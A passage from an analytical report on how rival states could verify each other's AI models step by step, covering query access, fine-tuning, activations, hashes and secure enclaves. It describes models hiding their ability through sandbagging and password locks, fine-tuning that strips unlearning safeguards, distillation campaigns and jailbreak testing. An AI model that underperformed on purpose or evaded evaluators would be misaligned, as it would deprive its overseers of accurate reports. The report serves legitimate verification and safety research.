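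A careful host could give the visitor the total log-probability of an answer the visitor names, but withhold the individual scores. It would need to cap these requests, because a visitor could otherwise rebuild the scores by naming one-token answers. Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks to companies, but their view depends partly on confidentiality agreements, which rival states could not rely on.

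### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning provides the best evidence that visitors find more with deeper access. Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from Llama 3, a small open model with eight billion parameters, producing 65 altered models. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model itself.

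On 64 of the 65 models, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt did. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt-based attack that most of the researchers had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The method that removed knowledge most cleanly cut the original model's score on a set of multiple-choice biology questions from 70 per cent to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. The best prompt raised the score only to 28 per cent, so a visitor limited to asking questions would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model itself raised the score to 66 per cent.

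Recovering it took little fine-tuning, with no run using more than 128 examples or 16 rounds of adjustment. All the models came from one small original, so larger ones may respond differently. Still, the result gives a visitor good reason to distrust a safety claim based on prompts alone.

Fine-tuning also undid the deception in the sandbagging game. When Taylor and colleagues let the second team train the models, a single correct worked answer restored the full performance of both cheating models. Yet the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. A visitor can therefore use fine-tuning to learn what a model can do, but cannot conclude from a higher score that the host cheated. Two governments would do better to act on the higher score than to argue about why the original score was lower.

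Worked answers helped only when they came from the same task as the test, and the team could get up to 16 of them from a stronger model. A visitor from the weaker side whose country has no stronger model would need human experts to write them. In the most dangerous fields, such experts are few and their answers may be state secrets. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that hide their ability in other ways.

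Fine-tuning reveals information to both sides. The visitor learns which data remove the model's safeguards. If the host runs the training on its own machines, it may see the visitor's examples and learn which weapons or targets the visitor's government is thinking about. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments that keep the company from observing the tests. Secure enclaves might one day protect both sides, but until then, a visitor may hold back its most revealing tests.

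### Activations and gradients

White-box access should let a visitor look for deception directly, and some evidence suggests it can. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly pointed to one of the cheating models across many tasks, and did better than studying transcripts. But the team that built the models had prepared for this by teaching some of them harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off false alarms. The detectives got contradictory evidence that they found hard to trust.

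AuditBench is less encouraging. Its investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Tools that read or alter activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations. One tool, meant to push a model towards honesty, cut the overall rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. None of the tools matched the best black-box method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected the tools, mistook noise for signal, or failed to draw a conclusion from good evidence. Skilled people might use the same tools better.

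These results seem to contradict those of Che and colleagues, who found that going beyond prompts helped a great deal, but the two studies asked different questions. Che and colleagues studied what a model could be made to do, which fine-tuning reveals well. Sheshadri and colleagues were looking for what a model was secretly inclined to do, and present tools for reading its internals are poor at finding that. A visitor mainly concerned with dangerous abilities may therefore gain more from fine-tuning than from the supposedly deeper step of reading activations. Neither step offers a reliable way to check for a hidden loyalty.

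Charnock and colleagues judge that white-box access carries the greatest security risk for the host, because activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including its weights. The host could reduce this risk by granting de facto white-box access, which keeps the weights on its own servers. Even so, it could reasonably postpone this step until tools for reading activations improve, because at present it would be taking a large risk to provide evidence that its rival may not be able to interpret.

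### A copy of the weights

A visitor with its own copy of the model can run any test in private, with no time limit, and can retest the model years later with better methods. No other step allows such firm conclusions about one particular model.

The host gives up the model and any control over its use. Experiments by Che and colleagues suggest the visitor could remove most safeguards from the copy with little effort. The copy's value depends on how soon the visitor could have built something similar. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a study of how models withstand tampering, the best models with published weights trail the best closed ones by only several months. A stolen or donated model may therefore save a rival less time than its owner fears, although a rival with a few months' lead in finding software flaws could still do serious damage. A host could hand over an outdated model more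 safely, but the visitor would then learn little about the current one.

Even with a full copy of a model, the visitor still has to find out whether the host actually uses it, how the host trained it, and what other models the host has.

### What the model cannot show by itself

Brundage and colleagues address these questions with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusion. That depends on evidence about the company as well as on access to the model. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

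| Level | Typical access and duration | What auditors would still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries with filters off, reasoning and logits, for weeks or a few months | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and staff interviews, for months | Long-running concealment and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data and continuous monitoring, for years | Extremely sophisticated deception and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
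| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams, without a break | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

They suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards may require AAL-4. In January 2026 they considered this level infeasible, but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They also doubt that a very sceptical party would rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. If they are right, two rivals could open all their models to white-box testing and still not trust the result.

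This standard is too strict for some purposes. A visitor needs very high assurance to accept that a rival's model cannot do something dangerous, but much less to accept that it can, because a successful demonstration is evidence even when the host is dishonest. Early steps are therefore more useful for revealing dangers that both states face than for proving the host's restraint.

Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, raise a different objection to deeper access. They study audits of online platforms and reply to Casper and colleagues. They grant that black-box audits need many queries and are easy to manipulate. But they argue that a black-box method works on any system, whereas a deeper one has to fit the particular model and often relies on what its owner discloses, and each disclosure gives the owner another chance to cheat. They cite research in which a platform hands over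 a doctored sample of its data that passes a fairness test and that the auditor cannot distinguish from a genuine sample. They recommend assuming as little as possible about the system and confirming any assumptions through outside enforcement, such as legal access to servers.

This objection is stronger between rival states than in Europe's dealings with platforms, because no court can order a search of a rival's servers. It applies most to information, such as a summary of the training data, which the visitor has to take largely on trust. It applies less to fine-tuning, because the visitor can watch the model's abilities change. The visitor should probably prefer steps that let it work on the model directly to steps that only let it read about the model.

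### Is the first step cheap?

Charnock and colleagues consider black-box access compatible with strong security, which seems right for evaluators a company has chosen. When the evaluator is a rival, how much this access gives away depends on whether the model is already on sale. In a June 2026 letter, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic said that accounts linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million conversations with Claude in about six weeks. In September, it said the campaign had peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. A test with 30,000 questions would be about 1 per cent of that daily peak. If these figures are roughly right, a capped official test of a released model would add very little to what rivals already take.

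Unlike with a released model, an official visitor would be the first rival to collect answers from an unreleased one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. Nobody has published a safe limit on the number of queries. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had gathered, but does not say how many fewer. It also found that a distilled model could become more capable in biology or cyber operations even when the exchanges hardly touched on those subjects, so a ban on sensitive questions would not fully protect the host.

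The American government supports the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies and says they significantly shortened their development times by extracting billions of tokens from American models. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only in September 2025. The agencies and Anthropic also have an interest in the dispute, so the size of the benefit to Chinese developers remains uncertain.

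In the same advisory, the agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which creates a practical problem for testing. Anthropic's warning signs of distillation include large volumes of repetitive questions about a few subjects, and a systematic safety test looks the same. The host would have to exempt the visitor from these defences, and the visitor would have to believe that the host had done so. Otherwise a low score might reflect the host's precautions rather than the model itself.

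Even a small test would also be politically difficult. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that senior American officials had become more vocal in calling distillation theft. They would have to defend giving Chinese experts official access to the same kind of material. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

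The first step therefore reveals little of the host's technology only if the two sides limit it to a released model with its filters on, its reasoning hidden and a cap on queries. The visitor then learns little more than a paying customer could. AL1 access to an unreleased model would teach the visitor far more about the dangers ahead, but the host would have to hand over the reasoning that distillers have worked hard to obtain.

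## How can each side check that a step was honoured?

A score from a rival's model is useful only if the visitor's government can trust how it was produced. The government needs to know whether the host supplied its real and strongest model (identity), whether that model performed at full ability (effort), and whether the host gave all the access it promised (access). The host needs to know whether the visitor used that access only as agreed (use). Each question needs different evidence. For example, even if a host proved that it had submitted the model it sells, the visitor might still not know everything that model can do.

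### Matching two copies of a model

Even in ordinary commercial testing, a developer may be tempted to submit one model for safety evaluation and sell another. As Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, the version that does best in the evaluation may not be the one that customers find most useful.

The usual remedy is a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Before the test, the host can commit itself to a model by publishing

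c = H(weights, code),

where H is the hash function and the code is the program that runs the model. Nobody can work back from c to the weights. If a fresh calculation gives c during the test and again when the model is in use, the weights and code were the same both times.

A host could cheat by finding two different models with the same hash, one to show and one to use, but with a sound 256-bit function this would take about 2^128 attempts by trial and error. Lying about the calculation would be far easier, because a host that controls the machine can report c while running something else. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart expect the method to need secure hardware.

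Even a harmless change to a model also changes its hash, and developers often modify models between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest cryptographically secured audit trails, which record each change and could show that the released model is a slightly altered version of the tested one. But a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so the two sides would need to agree on which kinds of change to allow as well as how many.

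A visitor without a trustworthy hash can still compare behaviour, by repeating the test on the public product. This is a crude method. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and the visitor gives 1,000 questions to the test copy and 1,000 equally hard ones to the public product. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02,

so a gap of up to about four percentage points could easily be chance. Log-probabilities allow a much finer comparison, because two copies of one model should give nearly identical scores to every token, apart from small variations caused by the hardware. For an unreleased model, there is no public product to compare.

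### The model that the host never declared

A hash commits the host to the file it handed over but contains no information about any other file. Suppose the host submits model M1 and keeps a stronger model, M2, in another building. Every hash, score and signature for M1 would be the same if M2 did not exist, so no examination of M1 can rule out M2.

To rule out that the host had trained a stronger model, the visitor would need an account of the host's computing. Inspectors could add up the hours that the host's AI chips were available, subtract the uses they had verified, and check whether the remainder was enough to train such a model. For example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify the use of 190 million, 26 million remain. If training a model stronger than M1 takes at least 60 million, the host cannot have trained one on those chips in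 that period.

The 60 million is the least certain figure in this calculation. Scher and Thiergart warn that better algorithms reduce the computing needed and that developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. The calculation also leaves out chips that the host never declared, which only whistleblowers or spies might reveal.

Intelligence agencies might notice a very capable model if a country used it widely in its economy. Scher and Thiergart think a model used only for cyber operations or for developing more AI would be harder to detect, and these are among the uses a rival would fear most. In an early step, the country being checked should therefore make a claim that the visitor can test, such as "this is the model that serves our customers" rather than "this is our strongest model".

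### Secrets on both sides

The visitor has secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues use set notation to define the resulting conflict. Let P(H) be what the host wants to hide and R(V) what the visitor needs from the host. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

P(H) ∩ R(V) ≠ ∅.

The problem is mutual if what the visitor wants to hide also overlaps with what the host needs:

P(V) ∩ R(H) ≠ ∅.

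The host may want to hide details of the exact version of its model, while the visitor needs to know which version it is testing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the host give each version an arbitrary label that identifies it without describing it.

The visitor's set usually includes its test questions. A developer that sees them could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores unreliable. Concern about such leaks already affects commercial testing. Bucknall and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test evaluated only on a "semi-private" set of questions because it ran on machines OpenAI controlled.

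This complicates the most obvious check on the visitor, which is to record everything it does. Two states could hold the sessions in a guarded room on the host's territory, ban phones, and let the host's staff inspect whatever the visitor carries out. They could also keep a log that neither side can quietly edit. One simple design gives each exchange a hash that depends on the one before:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), question(t), answer(t)).

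If both teams sign the latest value every evening, a later change to any entry would alter all the values after it, so the log would no longer match the signatures. The log could settle an argument over how many questions the visitor asked or whether the host cut a session short. But the model runs on the host's computer, so the host can read every question. A government might accept this for a general test of software skills but refuse it for a test about nuclear weapons.

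### How a secure enclave can help

A secure enclave can hide the questions from the host and the weights from the visitor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two sides can check what the enclave is running. During production, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the enclave's chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

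As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. The chip then signs a statement, called the attestation, containing the list of hashes and a fresh random number sent by the visitor. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old attestation. The visitor compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Someone must also be able to build the same software from its source code and get an identical file. Otherwise, the visitor knows that some fixed program is running but not what it does. The visitor sends its questions only after these checks, and encrypts them so that only that enclave can read them.

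*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this from the test to later use. An enclave loads an encrypted model, runs the auditor's code and questions on it, and publishes a signed record that ties the result to hashes of the model, code and questions. When the model later goes into service in another enclave, that enclave computes the model's hash and runs it only if the hash matches the record. Each answer can carry a signature linking it to the audited model, so a visitor could check from abroad that the tested model is answering.

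Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They think a production version on suitable graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times, but a government could easily afford even the prototype's price.

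A more serious difficulty was that the full model did not fit, so they compressed it. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly, while the full model, which also had room for longer inputs, answered 58.9 per cent. The enclave can certify that it made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. A visitor worried about dangerous abilities should therefore insist on testing the full model.

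Commercial use of the same technology is growing. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing enclaves to keep users' prompts private. Miller also describes a researcher who planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. A reseller then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. Three companies are too few to judge the technology by, but the case suggests that providers that use enclaves can still come under suspicion.

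### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Two pilots have used enclaves for tests involving separate organisations. The first, in 2024, brought together Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe it as a small-scale test. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

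Neither side had anything to lose, so the pilot mainly tested the procedure. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture from the researcher, which would be a serious gap if the model were secret.

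Google DeepMind announced a second pilot in August 2026, this time with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI safety institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The Singapore institute used private questions designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singaporean society.

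Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs them, while the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. This gives that party the power to switch it off but no other privilege.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
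5. Each uploads its real files and code, and may black out sensitive parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it. The blacked-out parts may call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they have agreed should receive them.

The pilot used a single NVIDIA H100 graphics chip and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it in the pilot. As in 2024, the legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

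AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say this ends an old trade-off in which one side had to expose its secrets. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the pilot provides evidence that the procedure can work but none about Gemini's safety.

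The technical account is also more cautious than the announcement. Google's engineers could not rebuild the model's software entirely from public components during the project, so nobody could inspect all the code or confine it to the agreed list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the operating system, because that requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The largest models would also need many linked chips, and the 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips might leak information about a model.

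AVERI received the full answers, which would be another difficulty for a rival host. A host that cannot see the questions cannot tell whether the visitor is testing for danger or collecting material for distillation, so the approved code would have to limit what leaves the enclave. Releasing only a score between 0 and 999 would give the visitor at most about ten bits of information, whereas releasing 30,000 answers of 500 tokens each would give it 15 million tokens. But a visitor who receives only a score cannot read the failures or notice a fault in the scoring. The two sides might compromise by releasing the score and a small random sample of answers.

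### When the rival's companies make the hardware

The guarantee depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker not working together against a user. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which is reasonable for most users. In the Gemini pilot, though, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so AVERI had to rely on Intel, NVIDIA and the parts of Google's software that it could not inspect.

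A Chinese evaluator in AVERI's place would have had to rely on three American companies, any of which Washington could order to cooperate, possibly in secret. An American evaluator would have the same doubt about an enclave built and operated by Chinese companies. Trask and colleagues argue that the chip's lowest layer of software is the same for every customer, so the operator cannot alter it to target one customer. This is less reassuring when the adversary is a government. If a chip maker gave its government the certification keys, the government could imitate a genuine chip on its own machine, and no other customer would notice.

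The host may also keep the machine in its own building. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that NVIDIA's system was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. If the enclave fails there, the weights are still on the host's premises, but the host can see the visitor's questions and may send back a forged result. A sensible visitor would begin with questions whose exposure would do it little harm.

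One possible answer is to use several makers' chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each test on different kinds of enclave, so that each side can decide which result to believe. This makes forgery harder and leaks more likely. Suppose there is an independent 10 per cent chance that the rival controls any one maker's enclave. With three makers, the chance that it controls all of them, and could forge every result, is

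0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

The chance that it controls at least one, and could steal whatever passes through, is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27 per cent.

Even the first figure is too optimistic if all three makers answer to the same government.

The two states could instead inspect the hardware together. Baker and colleagues describe small computing clusters that both sides physically guard, and scans that check whether a chip's layout matches the published design. They list both as unsolved research and infrastructure problems. The clusters seem closer to practical use, since guarding a room is a familiar task, but guards cannot see a flaw that someone built into a chip at the factory.

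A neutral site would take the machine out of the host's control. Scher and Thiergart discuss data centres that both sides trust not to leak, where inspectors could work with a model much more freely than approved enclave code allows. The visitor would still need proof that the host had brought the right model. The host would take the larger risk, because it would have to move its weights out of its own building. It is also not obvious which country both Washington and Beijing would accept.

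The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a device meant to act as a neutral inspector. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note that the major powers would struggle to find a third party they all trusted. Their design would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can examine everything going in and out. This processor could sign a claim such as "this model scored below the limit" without revealing the model. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the signing key. All the designs would be public, and every state involved would monitor the factories to its own satisfaction.

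FlexHEG is still a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Their estimate assumed that someone would pay for the work. Passing its maker's tests would also not show that the device could withstand attack by a hostile intelligence agency.

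Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust any chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could show that a model with a given hash produced a given answer, while keeping the weights secret. Schnabl and colleagues dismiss existing versions as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed subjects including both approaches, sensors and the repetition of past computations. Enclaves are the most developed of these tools, but they still require trust in the manufacturer.

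### An honest test of a model that hides its ability

Even perfect hardware could not show whether a model performed at its full ability during a test. A host could submit a password-locked model, like those in the sandbagging game, and use exactly that model afterwards. The hashes would match and the attestation would be genuine, but the score would understate what the model can do.

Keeping the questions secret stops the host from training the model to fail particular questions, but not from teaching it to perform poorly across a whole subject. Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that withstand this kind of training a very difficult open problem. Their device might be able to verify that no such training took place, but only by examining training records that the host would want to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the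 full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

Fine-tuning can recover some hidden abilities, but it is hard to do inside a sealed test, because an investigator changes plans as results come in, while an enclave runs only code that both sides approved beforehand. Scher and Thiergart suggest an AI "evaluations bot" that the two states would build together and trust to run such experiments without revealing what it saw. Both states would first have to agree that the bot was competent and that neither of them could manipulate it.

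### Checks for each step

The table applies these methods to the steps described earlier. "Identity" here means only that the tested model is the one the host declared, because none of these checks can rule out a hidden model.

| Step | Identity | Effort | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered queries | Compare answers with the public product | No reliable check | Shared log; altered answers are hard to spot | Cap and log the queries |
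| Safeguards off, reasoning visible | Hash and attestation | Little beyond reading the reasoning | Attestation that no filter is running | Cap, log and on-site room |
| Log-probabilities | Compare scores with those of the deployed model, if available | Little more | Compare stated probabilities with sampled answers | Limit the scores released |
| Fine-tuning | Hash of the starting weights | Partial: training may restore hidden ability | Teach the model a harmless invented fact | Approve the training code; keep the tuned model on site |
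| Activations and gradients | Hash and attestation | Partial and unreliable | Change an activation and observe the effect | Restrict what leaves the machine |
| Copy of the weights | Visitor computes the hash, then needs one from the deployed model | Best opportunity, but no proof | The visitor has the files | No reliable check |

At the first step, the visitor can count its queries but has little protection against a host that subtly changes the answers. Attestation helps once the two sides have agreed to run the model without safeguards, because a filter is software and would appear in the list of hashes. This works only if the visitor can inspect all the code, which AVERI could not do.

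At the deeper steps, the visitor can check its access directly. If the host reports that a token has a probability of 0.2, the token should appear in roughly 200 of 1,000 samples. At the fine-tuning step, the visitor can train the model on an invented fact, such as the name of a fictional village's mayor, and then ask about it. A host that only pretended to run the training would struggle to answer many such questions correctly.

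Activations and gradients allow a similar test. If the visitor changes one activation by a small amount Δa, the model's output should change by approximately

Δoutput ≈ gradient × Δa.

Numbers that the host made up would probably fail this test after a few tries. The visitor would still need the hash to know which model it was examining, because numbers from a different genuine model would pass.

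The host's checks become less useful as the visitor takes more away. The host can enforce a query cap by itself and can stop a visitor from leaving its building with a disk, but it cannot see what the visitor's government does with the answers at home. Later similarities between the two countries' models might be a sign of distillation, but they could also come from shared public data.

Once the visiting state has a full copy of the weights, the host can no longer even count queries. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the host could encrypt the model so that it ran only on particular FlexHEG devices in the other country, with its safeguards in place. The visiting state could then ask its questions in private, and the host would know that nobody could extract the weights or modify the model. In the version they describe, the host would control how its rival used the model but could not withdraw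 access.

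## Has access to AI models ever been widened in stages?

Access to closed AI models has deepened over time, mainly where American companies opened their models to friendly governments. Those governments offered expertise in return, but no models of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, tested each other's models in 2025, but the level of access did not change during the exercise.

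### Two competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models that the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four of the models then used in ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI used a public programming interface to test Claude (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The models' refusal training apparently stayed in place, so each company got slightly more access than a customer does, but less than AL1.

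Each company found faults in the other's models. OpenAI reported that Claude followed a developer's rules well when a user tried to override them, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In tests designed to provoke false statements, Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

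The comparisons were not entirely fair. OpenAI's testers developed some of their attacks in conversations with particular models and then replayed them word for word to others, so they may have missed weaknesses in Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. A state's evaluators would probably also bring tests built around their own country's models. They would need time to adapt these tests, and the host would want to check the grading.

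Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude on 29 July 2025, about a month before the results came out, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to reverse engineer Claude or use it to develop competing products, and the company complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5 (The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*). The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

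Anthropic thus ended OpenAI's commercial access but kept access for safety testing open, and both companies went on to publish their findings. Two states might want the same separation, so that a dispute over chips did not automatically end the testing. The separation would be hard to police, because comparing a rival's model with one's own at coding is both a form of benchmarking and a way to build a better product, and the questions could be identical in both cases. A state could enforce its terms by switching off access, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic's terms already existed because OpenAI was a customer, while two governments would have to negotiate their own definition of misuse.

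OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and wrote about making future rounds easier to run. Neither company mentioned a second round in its August 2026 statement on outside testing, though one may have taken place.

### What governments have been allowed to see

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that it and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. CAISI reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, MeriTalk reported. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). Both models were American, so only the British institute gained access to another country's models.

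Access deepened in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's work with the institutes began as "initial consultations" and grew into continuing access at several stages of a model's development. The testers received versions of Claude ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They also received prototypes of its classifiers, which screen for misuse, and documents describing how the safeguards worked and where they had failed before.

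Anthropic also showed the testers the classifiers' scores. With a score, a tester can see how close a request came to getting past the filter, not just whether it was blocked, and can adjust the next attempt. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had moved the testers' access from AL1 into part of AL2.

OpenAI gave UK AISI a similar range of access from May 2025, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The access covered unreleased safeguards, models without certain guardrails, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. UK AISI confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

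The companies had good reason to keep working with government testers, because each round of testing improved their products. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met roughly every week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a type of attack that evaded them.

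A rival's evaluators who found a way past a model's safeguards might report it, or they might keep quiet and pass it to their own intelligence services, and the host would have no way of knowing what they had held back. They would have the strongest reason to report weaknesses that also endanger their own country, such as one that lets terrorists get help with a biological weapon. An early stage of access between rivals might therefore do better to test for that kind of misuse than for the model's ability to attack computer networks, which both governments may want to exploit.

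Government testing continued to expand. In November 2025, UK AISI reported testing a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and by July 2026 it was also testing leading companies' internal monitors. CAISI signed further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

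CAISI kept its access through the change of administration that ended the earlier AI talks with China. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the US government may take part. An American company may welcome their expertise, but a Chinese company hosting the same team would have to assume that it included people from American intelligence.

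### Limits on outside testers

Testers with deeper access did not always get enough time. Even UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Charnock and colleagues noted some improvement by January 2026, but they found that companies still often restricted outsiders to black-box access. A few recent evaluations, including work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, had allowed more time and access to the model's written reasoning.

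Brundage and colleagues also judged in January 2026 that current practice reached at most AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Two states could not simply copy these contracts, because much of the detail is secret and the developer writes most of the rules.

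None of the companies' or institutes' accounts describes an outside tester working directly with the activations, gradients or weights of a closed model. Even in the double-blind pilot with Gemini, the evaluators received only the answers. White-box access therefore seems untried even between a company and testers it has chosen. Two rivals that reached this step would have little experience to draw on.

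### Testing Chinese models without asking

Like CAISI, UK AISI has tested Chinese models with published weights, and it has used the results to track Chinese progress. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and a single exchange of visits could not have revealed that it was narrowing.

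The same method is less useful to China. A Chinese institute can download American models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama, but it would learn little from them about the strongest American systems, which are closed.

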